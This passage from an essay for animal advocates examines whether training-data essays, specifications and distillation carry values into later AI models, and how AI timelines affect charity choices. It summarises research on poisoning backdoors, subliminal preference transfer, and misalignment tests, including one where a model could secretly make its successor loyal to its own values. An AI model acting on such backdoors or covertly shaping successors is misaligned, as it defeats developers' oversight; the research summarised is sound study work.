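
The strongest evidence against influence shrinking in proportion to one's share of the training data comes from research on sabotage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when it meets a particular trigger. It found that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the documents made up a far smaller share of their training data.

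This might seem to mean that 250 good essays could give any model a concern for animals. But Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours in the study's own setup. There is also a likely reason why a contested value would be different. Let *a* be the amount of text that pushes a model one way on a question, and *c* the amount that pushes it other ways on the same question. The share that matters may then be:

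**Relevant share = a / (a + c)**

For a backdoor, *c* is about zero because no other text trains the model's response to the trigger, so the relevant share stays at about 100% however much unrelated text the developer adds. For the treatment of hens, *c* includes recipes, farming manuals and restaurant reviews, and it grows with the rest of the collection. If there are 250 essays on the topic and a million such documents, the essays' relevant share is 0.025%. If the developer uses twenty times as much of all other text, the share falls to 0.00125%.

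This explanation fits the backdoor results, but Souly and colleagues did not test it. A direct test would keep the number of documents on one side fixed and vary the amount of opposing text. If the explanation is right, an author will have more influence on questions that few others write about. For example, an essay on how to slaughter farmed shrimp humanely competes with far less text than one on whether people should eat meat.

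Unusual content can also have more influence on a model. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues trained models from three families on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text also gave vermilion as a possible colour for sand, human skin and polluted water. The lower the probability a model gave the key word before this training, the more the word spread into its other answers. Words with a prior probability above about one in a thousand hardly spread.

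However, each text took up one place in every batch of eight training examples for 20 to 40 batches in a row, which is more exposure than any ordinary essay gets. The spread was also a mistake, since nothing in the text was about sand. Sun and colleagues show that surprising text can have disproportionate side effects, but this doesn't show that a surprising argument is persuasive.

### Can 2,700 documents make a model more compassionate?

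Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, come closest to the essay's case because they tried to change one of a model's values. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, on about 2,700 documents. Another AI model wrote these in the style of policy memos, research abstracts and news reports. Many described AI systems that naturally develop empathy for animals, or institutions that get better results by considering animal welfare.

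The compassion test had 26 questions, such as how a city should move a colony of foxes out of a park. An AI judge graded each answer on points like whether it considered harm to the foxes. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, while one trained on a similar number of pro-animal questions and answers scored 40.4%. But the documents were much longer and supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the gap could come from the amount of text as well as its form.

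Brazilek and Tidmarsh next trained both models on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Later training on unrelated examples | Model trained on documents | Model trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The last difference is not statistically significant. Both models had received pro-animal training, so the table shows only that one kind of training lost its advantage over the other, not that the documents no longer had any effect.

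A second comparison gives a better idea of the documents' effect. Its control model had no pro-animal training and instead trained on documents about urban density, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh generated in the same way. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%, so a gap of about 11 points remained. The animal documents also raised scores on a separate test of compassion towards people, although they never mentioned people.

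These scores don't measure compassion alone. Ordinary instruction data raised an untuned model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, probably because the model got better at answering questions of any kind. The experiments also used only one fairly small model, and nobody has yet checked the AI judge against human experts.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh added the documents after Meta had finished pretraining, in a separate stage where the documents made up 100% of the text. If someone had mixed the same 5 million or so tokens into Llama 3's pretraining data, their share would have been about 3 in 10 million. The study therefore shows that a few thousand documents can change a model when a developer trains on them separately, but it gives no reason to expect the same from 2,700 essays on the internet.

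Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that mixing the documents throughout pretraining might work even better, though they also note that a model may remember best what it learned last. Wei and colleagues' timing results support the second idea, at least for memorised text. The documents also contained invented research findings and statistics, which an honest essayist couldn't use, and appeals to authority were especially effective.

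*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) mixed stories about AI systems into pretraining and the stage after it, at about 1% of the tokens. Stories of AI systems behaving well cut the model's rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while the same share of stories about AI systems behaving badly raised it only to 51%. If share alone determined influence, the two changes should have been closer in size. The starting point probably matters too, since the ordinary training text already contained a lot of discussion of misbehaving AI.

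Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants raised scores more than the same number of documents that recommended animal welfare without mentioning AI. Share of the training data can't explain this difference either. An advocate who can write only one essay might therefore do better to describe how a good AI system treats animals than to repeat the general case for treating them well.

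### Tracing the effect of one text

An essay's effect on a model is the difference between the model trained with the essay and the same model trained without it. Measuring this directly would require training the model twice, which is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers instead use data attribution, which estimates how a model's output would change if a developer removed a training example or gave it a different weight.

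Attribution estimates are not yet reliable enough for an author to use. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points to conflicting results, in which a simple keyword search beats more sophisticated methods on some tests and loses to them on others. Attribution also works less well when many documents repeat the same fact or when the collection contains distracting documents. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) call the problem "still largely unsolved" and add that commercial services don't disclose their training data, so an outsider can't check whether her essay is in it.

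Repetition would be a problem even for a perfect method of estimating influence. If a hundred essays make the same argument, removing any one of them may change nothing, while removing all hundred might change the model a lot. An author therefore loses influence when enough people have already made her point, as well as when too many people disagree with her. An estimate of a text's past influence also may not be a good guide to what to write next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones it should train on next.

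### The growth of machine-written text

AI-written text now dilutes human writing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) covers an analysis by Graphite, a marketing agency, of 55,400 English-language articles from a public archive of the web. The share that AI had mostly written or helped to write reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed at around half since early 2025.

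Researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive used a different sample and a broader definition. They estimated that AI had written some or all of the text on about 35% of new websites by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Both figures depend on software that detects AI writing, and many articles now mix human and machine work.

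If people write as much as before and machines write half of all new articles, each human author's share is half what it would otherwise be. This is a small change for someone whose share was already 7 in 100 million. Human shares would fall a hundredfold only if machines wrote 99% of new articles, and Axios reports no sign of further growth in the machine-written share.

Halving also depends on machine-written articles never repeating the author's argument. Suppose one human-written article in a thousand makes a certain case for animals. If machine-written articles make it equally often, the share of all articles that make it doesn't fall. If they make it half as often, the share falls by a quarter. If they make it more often, the share rises and f is above 1.

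Unusual arguments are the least likely to benefit. The researchers found that AI-written texts were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human-written ones, which they take as a sign that models drift towards the average of their training data. If so, minority views would lose some of their share as machine-written text spreads, while common views would keep theirs. But the finding is a correlation, and some of the similarity could come from what people use AI to write about.

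### Developers change the shares

A text's share of the internet differs from its share of a model's training data because developers filter what they collect. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models with 6.6 billion parameters scored higher on standard tests when trained on selected text rather than unfiltered text, however much compute was used. The best results came from choosing text that resembled the tests themselves. A moral essay may not look much like a test question, so this kind of filter could remove it.

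If a developer keeps one document in ten, an essay that passes the filter has ten times its former share of the training data, and one that fails has none. An essay with an average chance of passing has the same expected share as before, but its small, certain influence will now either grow or be erased. Careful writing on a well-regarded site probably has a better than average chance of passing. If the filter also removes most machine-written text, human authors could regain the share they lost to that text.

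Developers also decide how often to repeat the text they keep. A document that a model trains on four times counts roughly as four documents, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the recommended number of repeats falls as models and their training sets grow. Based on its projections, the paper recommends four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters with a moderate amount of text, and suggests that paraphrasing stops being useful for models of 7 billion parameters or more with large training sets. These recommendations concern general performance, so a developer who wanted to teach a model a particular value might still repeat or paraphrase the relevant text.

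Alexander expects companies to go further and settle sensitive questions such as religion in post-training, whatever the balance of opinion in the training text. Even before that stage, a developer's choices can matter far more than an outside author's work. If a company devoted 1% of a 15-trillion-token training set to documents about good conduct, as in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, it would add 150 billion tokens, as much text as 150,000 authors writing a million tokens each.

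## Do values put into today's models carry over to later ones?

If an essay makes one model kinder to animals, that effect will matter after the transition only if it survives that model's post-training and then the model's replacement by later ones. Either step could erase the effect or only shrink it.

### What post-training leaves

*Alignment Pretraining* also measured the first filter. It compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus documents invented for the study, which described well-behaved AI systems for one version and badly behaved systems for the other.

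Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the bad action. All four versions then went through the same post-training, which included 2.15 million example conversations. The last column of the table shows the rates when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

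| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After, with no system prompt | After, with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |

Post-training weakened the effect of the documents about well-behaved AI but did not remove it. The documents lowered the rate by 36 points before post-training and by 22 points after it, so f is about 0.6. With other system prompts, f is as high as 0.8. A similar fraction of the effect survived on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

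The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by 6 points before post-training, but afterwards the model did 8 points better than the ordinary one, which makes f about −1.3. The researchers suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour early on may be easier to train out of it. When they added such documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the rate was 29 points higher before post-training and still 11 points higher afterwards. An advocate who writes about AI systems mistreating animals therefore can't easily predict whether her writing will make later behaviour better or worse.

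These results count against a strong version of Scott Alexander's view that post-training will override the text a model has read. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that even if a company never addresses religion directly, its other training will shift the model's religious opinions, as training for helpfulness seems to shift models towards Buddhism. In the experiment, more than half of the good documents' effect survived post-training that wasn't aimed at the behaviours tested. The safety examples in that post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content, whereas the test was about deception and the pursuit of power.

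But Alexander's prediction is mainly about subjects that companies do address, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning and training on a written constitution, both of which leading companies now use. Personality tests of the same models fit his prediction better, since post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as Machiavellianism.

Developers might also reach the same result without the extra documents. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size, had a misalignment rate of 15% after its own post-training, close to the 13% for the model trained on the good documents. If better post-training lowered every model's rate to about that level, the documents would make little difference.

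The treatment of animals probably falls between deception and religion. Few companies have a strong reason to target it, but unrelated training can still weaken a model's concern for animals, as it did in the compassion experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh. A retention of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a value that post-training doesn't target, but retention could be close to zero for a value that a company deliberately trains against.

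### Old text in new training sets

When a company pretrains a new model from scratch, it discards the old model's parameters, including any changes that training on the essay made to them. The most direct way for the essay to affect the new model is to be in its training data too.

Developers reuse old collections of training data. *Alignment Pretraining* took its web text from a collection that other researchers had described in 2024, and its example conversations from a set built for OLMo 3. That set includes about 90,000 examples from a 2022 collection. An essay in a popular collection could influence every model trained on that collection, even if the previous model had learned nothing from the essay.

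Newer text and developers' filters can still weaken or block this route, and it ends abruptly if the company stops using the collection.

### Text written by earlier models

Existing models already write some of the text that later models learn from. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, produced the nearly 15 million documents in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found that the results depended substantially on which model wrote the documents. A model that had absorbed some concern for animals might mention their welfare more often, and a later model could learn from those passages as it does from human writing.

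A preference can also spread through text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this "subliminal learning" in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without telling it anything about cats. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal much more often than before.

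In those experiments, the preference mostly passed only between models that shared a base model, meaning the model after pretraining. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original explanation that when a student has the same starting parameters as the teacher, learning to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's. The same parameters affect both which animal a model names and which numbers it writes. A student with those starting parameters can therefore learn to copy the numbers by making roughly the changes that made the teacher like cats, and as a side effect it comes to like cats too.

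A model with different parameters may learn to copy the numbers through changes that have nothing to do with cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that teacher and student must share whatever internal structure connects the preference to the numbers. If that is right, inheritance through such data is all-or-nothing. A new release built on the old base model could pick up the preference, while one built on a new base model would get none of it from the same numbers, so replacing the base model would erase the effect.

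Later experiments have mostly found a steep drop rather than a complete loss. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student from the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a student from Meta's Llama family did so in a few percent. The Llama model had never named cats in 1,000 answers before this training, so some of the preference did transfer between the families, but only about a twentieth as much as within Qwen.

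Tang and colleagues ran a much larger set of comparisons on small open models. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in a control group. The median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. In the OLMo family, the median increase fell less, from 9.6 points to 2.5.

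Some transfers fail completely. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the transfer of a skill, counting letters, rather than a preference. A student built from the same model as the teacher got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is within a single model. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the model (LoRA), but not when they updated all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference while updating every parameter, though in a much smaller model. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no prompt. A value that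 appears only under one prompt would be of little use to an advocate, even if it passed to every later model.

Lists of numbers are an unusually hard test because they contain nothing about animals for a different model to learn from. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the teacher model answers a broad range of questions. Ordinary prose is therefore more likely than numbers to carry a value to a new base model, and prose that openly discusses animals should carry it more easily still.

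### Distillation

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers, as in the number experiments, or from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. The second method passes on much more information.

Tang and colleagues tested this by having student models write ordinary text, with references to the chosen animal removed, while the teacher supplied its probabilities at each step. Sharing a base model no longer gave a consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with compatible tokenizers. Much of the preference seems to pass through the probabilities of animal names, because transfer fell sharply when the researchers left those names out of the training signal.

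The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them. That would help values carry over from older models to larger successors. However, companies commonly use distillation to train a small model from a large one.

Distillation can also pass on the teacher's training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero and Gu, 2025) found that models readily repeat examples from their own post-training, and that training a base model on the recovered examples restored a meaningful amount of the original model's performance. A company that distils from an older model may therefore be training partly on that model's data without having access to the original dataset. If the data included examples of concern for animals, the new model could learn from them.

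### Written specifications

Some developers describe how a model should behave in a document called a specification or constitution, which they use in post-training. They can copy a sentence unchanged from one version of the document to the next, however different the models are. If advocates persuaded a company to write "sentient beings" instead of "humans", the company could still be using that exact wording when it trains its tenth model.

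An editor can delete a specification's wording in a minute, so its effect can end abruptly, much like that of a corporate pledge. The effect can also fade while the words stay the same, if the company gives them less weight in training or a new model interprets them more narrowly.

### Will developers and markets keep the value?

The two researchers who advised Anima International see some reasons to think advocates' influence on current models would last. Companies may keep using similar training methods out of inertia, or copy today's constitutions into new methods. A long-term commitment from a developer, or a regulation, could outlast any particular model. Today's models also generate training data for their successors. But the researchers call these arguments fairly fragile, because future methods may have nothing to do with constitutions, and a company may undo a change that annoys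 its customers.

Their example of such a change is a model that refuses to explain how to cook veal. A model that mentions a humane way to keep rats out of a kitchen would cost its developer almost nothing, so the company would have much less commercial reason to remove that behaviour. Advocates may have to choose between a demanding value that companies soon drop and a mild one that lasts.

Competition could remove a value even if no developer wanted that. The researchers compare AI systems to farmers, who can't easily treat animals well if crueller farms undercut them. If concern for animals made AI systems less competitive, people might use other systems, and the kinder ones would become rare. A small disadvantage would dilute the value gradually, but if one type of system took over the whole market, the effect would be close to a reset.

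Evidence from past model generations is hard to interpret. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured the values of successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models and found that those values became more tightly clustered, most strongly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. Alignment procedures also moved the models' values in new directions. The clustering could mean that models inherit values from their predecessors, or only that companies keep training on similar text with similar methods. In either case, a value held by only a few models might be lost as the rest converge.

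### Multiplying the losses

Suppose post-training keeps half of the essay's effect on the first model. The company then replaces the model three times before the transition, and each new model, after its own post-training, has half of the effect its predecessor had. The fraction left is:

**0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625**

So about 6% of the effect remains. If one of the replacements uses a new method that passes on nothing, none of it remains, however much survived the other steps.

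A developer's choice of method isn't certain in advance, so an estimate can combine the risk of a reset with dilution. If each of three replacements has a 10% chance of passing on nothing and otherwise keeps half, the expected fraction remaining is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5)³, or about 4.6%. The risk of a reset reduces the expected effect by roughly a quarter, and dilution reduces it by seven eighths, so in this example an advocate would gain more from better retention than from eliminating the risk of a reset. If each replacement kept 80% instead of half, with no risk of a reset, 26% would remain.

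Dilution can also be so severe that it hardly differs from a reset. The value might be able to pass between different model families only through meaningless data, with each replacement keeping a twentieth of it, as in the cat experiment with Qwen and Llama. About one part in 160,000 would then remain after the four steps.

These products assume that each model gets the value only from the one before it. If the last model trains on the essay itself, the three replacements don't matter. Post-training then halves the essay's effect once, and only competing text shrinks it further. If there is five times as much text on the subject by then, and influence is proportional to share, a tenth of the effect remains. A new method that ignored every earlier model's output would leave that tenth intact, provided it still learned from human writing.

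## How does the choice of model change which interventions come out best?

Suppose an animal charity can afford one of three projects, and an AI transition will come in exactly ten years. The charity could install slaughterhouse equipment that does 10 units of good a year for twenty years, starting now. It could campaign for a law that takes effect in year 10 and does 12 units a year until year 40. Or it could train advocates, who would do 50 units after the transition if they kept all their influence and the stakes stayed as they are today.

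| Project | Good before the transition | Good after it, if nothing is lost | Total if f = 0 | Total if f = 0.4 | Total if f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 140 | 200 |
| Law | 0 | 360 | 0 | 144 | 360 |
| Training | 0 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

The equipment does much better under a reset, but the law does slightly better if 40% of later effects remain. They are equal when 100 + 100f = 360f, or when f is about 0.385. A 60% chance of a reset has the same expected totals as a certain loss of 60%, so a charity that ranks these two projects by expected value only needs to know whether its average f is above or below 0.385.

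An earlier transition can favour the slower project. If f is 0.3 and the transition comes in year 10, the equipment wins by 130 to 108. If the transition comes in year 5 instead, the law wins by 108 to 95. The law's value stays the same because all its benefits come after the transition in both cases, while the equipment's falls because the transition now reduces its benefits in fifteen of its twenty years. A late transition also favours the law. If it comes after about year 27, the law wins even under a complete reset, because by then it has done more good than the equipment ever will.

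The training is never the best of the three projects at today's stakes, but it is the only one whose value grows with the stakes. If the advocates' share of influence falls to a tenth while the stakes grow G-fold, the training is worth 50 × 0.1 × G, or 5G, which exceeds the value of the law (still at 40% retention) when G is above 28.8. If the share shrinks as fast as the stakes grow, the training stays at 50 units and is always worth less than the law. Under a reset, the training is worth nothing at any G.

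### One value of f or several

If a charity applies the same f to every project, f can change their ranking only through the timing of their benefits. It removes the same fraction of each project's later benefits, so projects that do most of their good late lose the largest share of their value. Two projects with the same proportion of early and late benefits stay in the same order whatever f is.

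Using a separate f for each intervention can reverse the order for other reasons. At a common f of 0.3, the equipment beats the law by 130 to 108. But if slaughterhouses close and the equipment's f is 0, while the law also protects animals outside farming and its f stays at 0.3, the law wins by 108 to 100. If slaughterhouses instead keep running with the same equipment and its f is 0.9, the equipment wins even if the law keeps 40% of its effect. A single percentage, of the kind that Clatterbuck rejected, can't represent either case.

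### The Cross-Cause Fund's 40% discount

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, started with a shared 40% discount on non-AI work. One commenter asked whether the discount was large enough, because he doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare given the progress of AI. Marcus A. Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, had chosen the discount after informal consultation. He replied that it was large enough to cover both extinction and futures in which the effect of other work is "reduced or eliminated".

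The launch announcement from Rethink Priorities defines the discount more narrowly. The model contains several worldviews, each a set of beliefs about ethics, evidence and risk. If a worldview includes a 40% probability of a near-term AI catastrophe, the model takes 40% off that worldview's score for every fund that doesn't work on AI. Webster describes the discount the same way in her account of the first round of grants in *Cross-Cause Fund*.

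The two definitions can lead to very different numbers. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 40% chance of catastrophe. She also expects that, in half of the remaining futures, AI will make a project pointless before it does any good. The project then keeps only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of its expected value, so the discount should be 70%. A 40% discount covers both kinds of loss only if the chance of catastrophe is below 40%.

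A more important problem is that the cut applies to a fund's whole score, so it reduces both terms of the formula B + f × A, including the good the fund does before any transition (B). For the charity's projects, this keeps the law ahead of the equipment at any discount below 100%. The law leads by 216 to 120 after a 40% cut and by 36 to 20 after a 90% cut. If the 90% cut applied only to later benefits, the equipment would lead by 110 to 36.

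### Why a 90% discount moves so little money

Davis reports that a 90% discount on the other funds would hardly help AI work. This is surprising, because those funds would keep 10% of their value instead of 60%, making AI work look six times better by comparison. He attributes the result to interactions between attitudes to risk, diminishing returns, overall cost-effectiveness and how the model combines worldviews.

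The launch version used fourteen worldviews and combined them in nine ways, some of which work like a negotiation over the budget. If a worldview rates an animal fund 100 times as highly as an AI fund after the 40% cut, it still rates the animal fund about 17 times as highly after a 90% cut, so its preferred split would not change. The ranking would reverse only for a worldview that had preferred the animal fund by a factor of less than six. Five of the fourteen worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, ignore everything more than a century away, so they give AI safety no credit for protecting the enormous populations that might live after that.

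Attitudes to risk can make the discount irrelevant to which intervention comes out best. Some worldviews give extra weight to avoiding harm, which counts against work on AI policy because it could backfire. If an AI fund scores −5 under such a worldview and an animal fund scores 60, the animal fund is ahead even after the discount cuts its score to 10. As Davis explains, a donor still needs a certain attitude to risk to back a long shot, even if everything else becomes less effective.

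Diminishing returns also limit how much an AI fund can receive. The model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and lowers a fund's score each time the fund receives money. Under the revised rules in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a fund gets nothing more once its returns have fallen to zero. If an AI fund has already reached that point, discounting other work cannot increase the amount it receives.

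The real sums have been much smaller so far. Webster puts the first round at just over $700,000, less than one of the model's steps, so diminishing returns within that round can't explain why the fund spread the money so widely. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* defends the split by treating each gift as part of one very large donation. That makes sense if many other donors follow the same advice, but a donor who expects few others to follow it has less reason to spread her own gift.

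Davis also says the model gives less money to global catastrophic risks as a whole, including AI, when the discount is higher. He thinks this is probably because the discount lowers the scores of work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. That can't be the full explanation, because the discount lowers the animal funds' scores just as much. Rethink Priorities is preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis that might explain the result. Until then, the evidence that the discount hardly matters is Davis's report of what the model does.

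### Smaller effects and less likely effects

Davis wants to separate smaller effects from less likely ones. The distinction matters in this model because its risk-averse worldviews penalise a fund that might have no impact. How much money goes to AI could therefore depend more on whether a loss is certain or only possible than on its size.

The revised Rethink Priorities model has a separate AI multiplier for each fund and treats extinction separately. A multiplier can be above 1, for instance if AI speeds up the research a fund pays for, or below 1 if AI undermines the fund's plan or would produce the same result without the fund. Each worldview also has "wash-out" factors, which reduce the value of effects in six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead. These settings can represent both the differences between funds that Clatterbuck wanted and the differences in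 timing that the 40% cut left out.

For the charity's projects, a transition that leaves 40% of later effects corresponds to a multiplier of 0.7 for the equipment (140 out of 200) and 0.4 for the law (144 out of 360). But Rethink Priorities uses the same multiplier for a fund under every worldview. A worldview that counted only the first ten years would value the equipment at 100 units. The transition wouldn't affect any of these, but the 0.7 multiplier would wrongly reduce them to 70. A separate multiplier for each fund in each period would solve that problem. Separate multipliers still wouldn't distinguish a certain loss from a possible one, because a multiplier describes only the change in expected cost-effectiveness.

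### Shrimp stunners and human lives

Vasco Grilo calculated how much a charity with a short delay would lose if its later effects didn't count. His example was the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives shrimp producers machines that stun the animals electrically before slaughter. In a comment on the advice from Lizka and West, Grilo allowed a year between a donation and an agreement with a producer, then another seven months before the machine was running, for a total delay of 1.58 years. He assumed the benefits would then last ten years.

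If nothing after year 5 counts, 3.42 of those ten years remain, so the project keeps 34.2% of its cost-effectiveness. If nothing after year 10 counts, 8.42 years remain and it keeps 84.2%. Both figures assume a complete reset. If 40% of the later effect remained, they would rise to about 61% and 91%.

Grilo did the same calculation for saving a person with seventy years left to live, and found that 7.14% of the effect falls within five years and 14.3% within ten. (He was calculating how human population affects farmland and the small animals in its soil, but the fractions are the same for the years of life themselves.) So the five-year cut-off makes the shrimp project look 4.8 times better relative to saving lives than it did with no cut-off, and the ten-year cut-off 5.9 times better. The later cut-off helps the shrimp project more because its delay of 1.58 years takes up a smaller share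 of ten years than of five.

However, this comparison treats a saved life as worthless after the transition, which is hard to defend. If a charity saves a child in 2027 and the transition comes in 2037, she is still alive afterwards unless the transition kills her, and without the charity she would still be dead. If her life keeps its full value while the stunners keep none of their later effect, the shrimp project becomes about 16% less attractive relative to saving lives under the ten-year cut-off. The choice of f for each effect matters more here than the choice between five years and ten.

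Of the invertebrate charities Grilo had recommended, he would still recommend only the Shrimp Welfare Project under either cut-off, because the others depend on slower research. But he doesn't use a cut-off himself. He expects about twenty years to pass before AI can do all remote work, and he would still count benefits after that.

### Does a fivefold advantage make up for the delay?

Some animal advocates think their colleagues have become too quick to abandon slow projects. According to one argument from a 2026 online discussion, a slow project is still the better choice if its expected value is more than five times that of a fast one, because few people put the chance of no major change over the next ten years below 10%.

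If the other 90% of futures bring a reset, this conclusion is wrong. A slow project worth 5 units has an expected value of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, while a fast project that delivers its benefits before the transition is worth 1. The slow project would have to be worth ten times as much as the fast one for their expected values to be equal.

The slow project's fivefold advantage is enough if it keeps at least 20% of its effect on average. The 10% chance of no major change provides half of that. To provide the rest, the project must keep about 11% of its effect in the futures that do change, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11 is about 0.2. Even if it kept nothing in those futures, it would match the fast project if the fast one lost half of its own value, perhaps because the transition came sooner than expected. If "expected value" already allows for the transition, the slow project is better by definition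 and the 10% is irrelevant.

The person who made the argument also guesses that AI makes short-term projects three or four times as good, relative to medium-term ones, as they were before. If short-term projects lose no value, medium-term projects keep between 25% and 33% of theirs, so a medium-term project that was five times as good as a short-term one would still be better. The conclusion may therefore be right, but it depends on both a chance that no transition comes and some reason to think that effects survive one.

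An advocate's estimate that her slow project is worth five times as much as a fast one also has to allow for failures unrelated to AI. Suppose a fifteen-year plan needs five things to hold, such as steady funding and a stable government, and each has an independent 97% chance of holding in any given year. Even without AI, the plan has only about a 10% chance of reaching its end. If her estimate leaves this out, the fast project may be the better choice.

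### Quick payoffs

Under the reset model, a charity should look for projects that finish most of their work before the transition. Ben West gives the example of choosing between saving 4 animals a year indefinitely and saving 5 a year for ten years. If farming stays relevant for twenty years, the indefinite project saves 80 animals and the shorter one saves 50. If farming becomes irrelevant in ten, the indefinite project saves only 40 and the shorter one still saves 50. West concludes that tactics such as delaying the construction of a factory farm may be relatively more valuable when timelines are short. Grilo replied that a five-year delay prevents the same five years of farming in either case, provided that farming lasts long enough for the delay to matter. The delay therefore moves up the ranking only because the alternatives lose value.

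In *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, forum writer Hazo compares how quickly common projects help animals. Stunning machines can help as soon as a slaughterhouse installs them, and one slaughterhouse may serve many farms. Cage-free barns can take months or years to build or convert. Replacing fast-growing chickens with slower-growing breeds can take years because breeders must first raise several generations of parent birds. Even persuading people to eat less beef may not reduce the number of cattle for 18 to 22 months, because the cattle that farmers will slaughter in that time are already alive.

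A charity that chooses projects only by speed might reject a better one to save a year. Hazo suggests that a campaign may achieve most when it surprises the industry, but producers then have to build new barns from scratch. Campaigns that farmers expect take effect sooner, partly because some of the change would have happened anyway. A commenter who works on corporate campaigns said that breeders have already built up stocks of slower-growing chickens, so expansion now takes a year or two. The commenter also said that a chicken's breed affects its welfare much more than the method of slaughter does.

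### Flexible resources

A donor who expects today's methods to stop working, but can't tell what will replace them, has a reason to keep some of her money. Rethink Priorities says that new opportunities and large investment returns could justify a risk-neutral donor saving a decent proportion of her portfolio. As a rough rule, it suggests giving away at least 2–8% over the whole period before transformative AI, planning to give more later, and raising donations if the technology doesn't arrive. It advises donors to give more now if they are concerned about AI safety or think transformative AI is unlikely within ten years.

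Saving to give later makes sense only if the returns outweigh the risk of losing the money. Suppose an investment grows fivefold, the donor has a 50% chance of keeping it and still wanting to give it away, and each dollar then does half as much good as it would today. Waiting is expected to do 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as much good as giving now. If that chance is 30%, waiting is expected to do only 0.75 times as much. Governments might also seize the largest gains, and if many donors save, each later dollar will do less good.

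Organisations can also be flexible. Davis points out that a grant to an animal-welfare fund doesn't commit the fund to today's projects forever, and that AI might make it much cheaper to monitor how farms treat animals. The commenter who questioned the 40% discount replied that organisations often find it hard to change course. If he is right, money in an investment account is more flexible than money already given to a specialised charity.

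### Lasting shares and AI values

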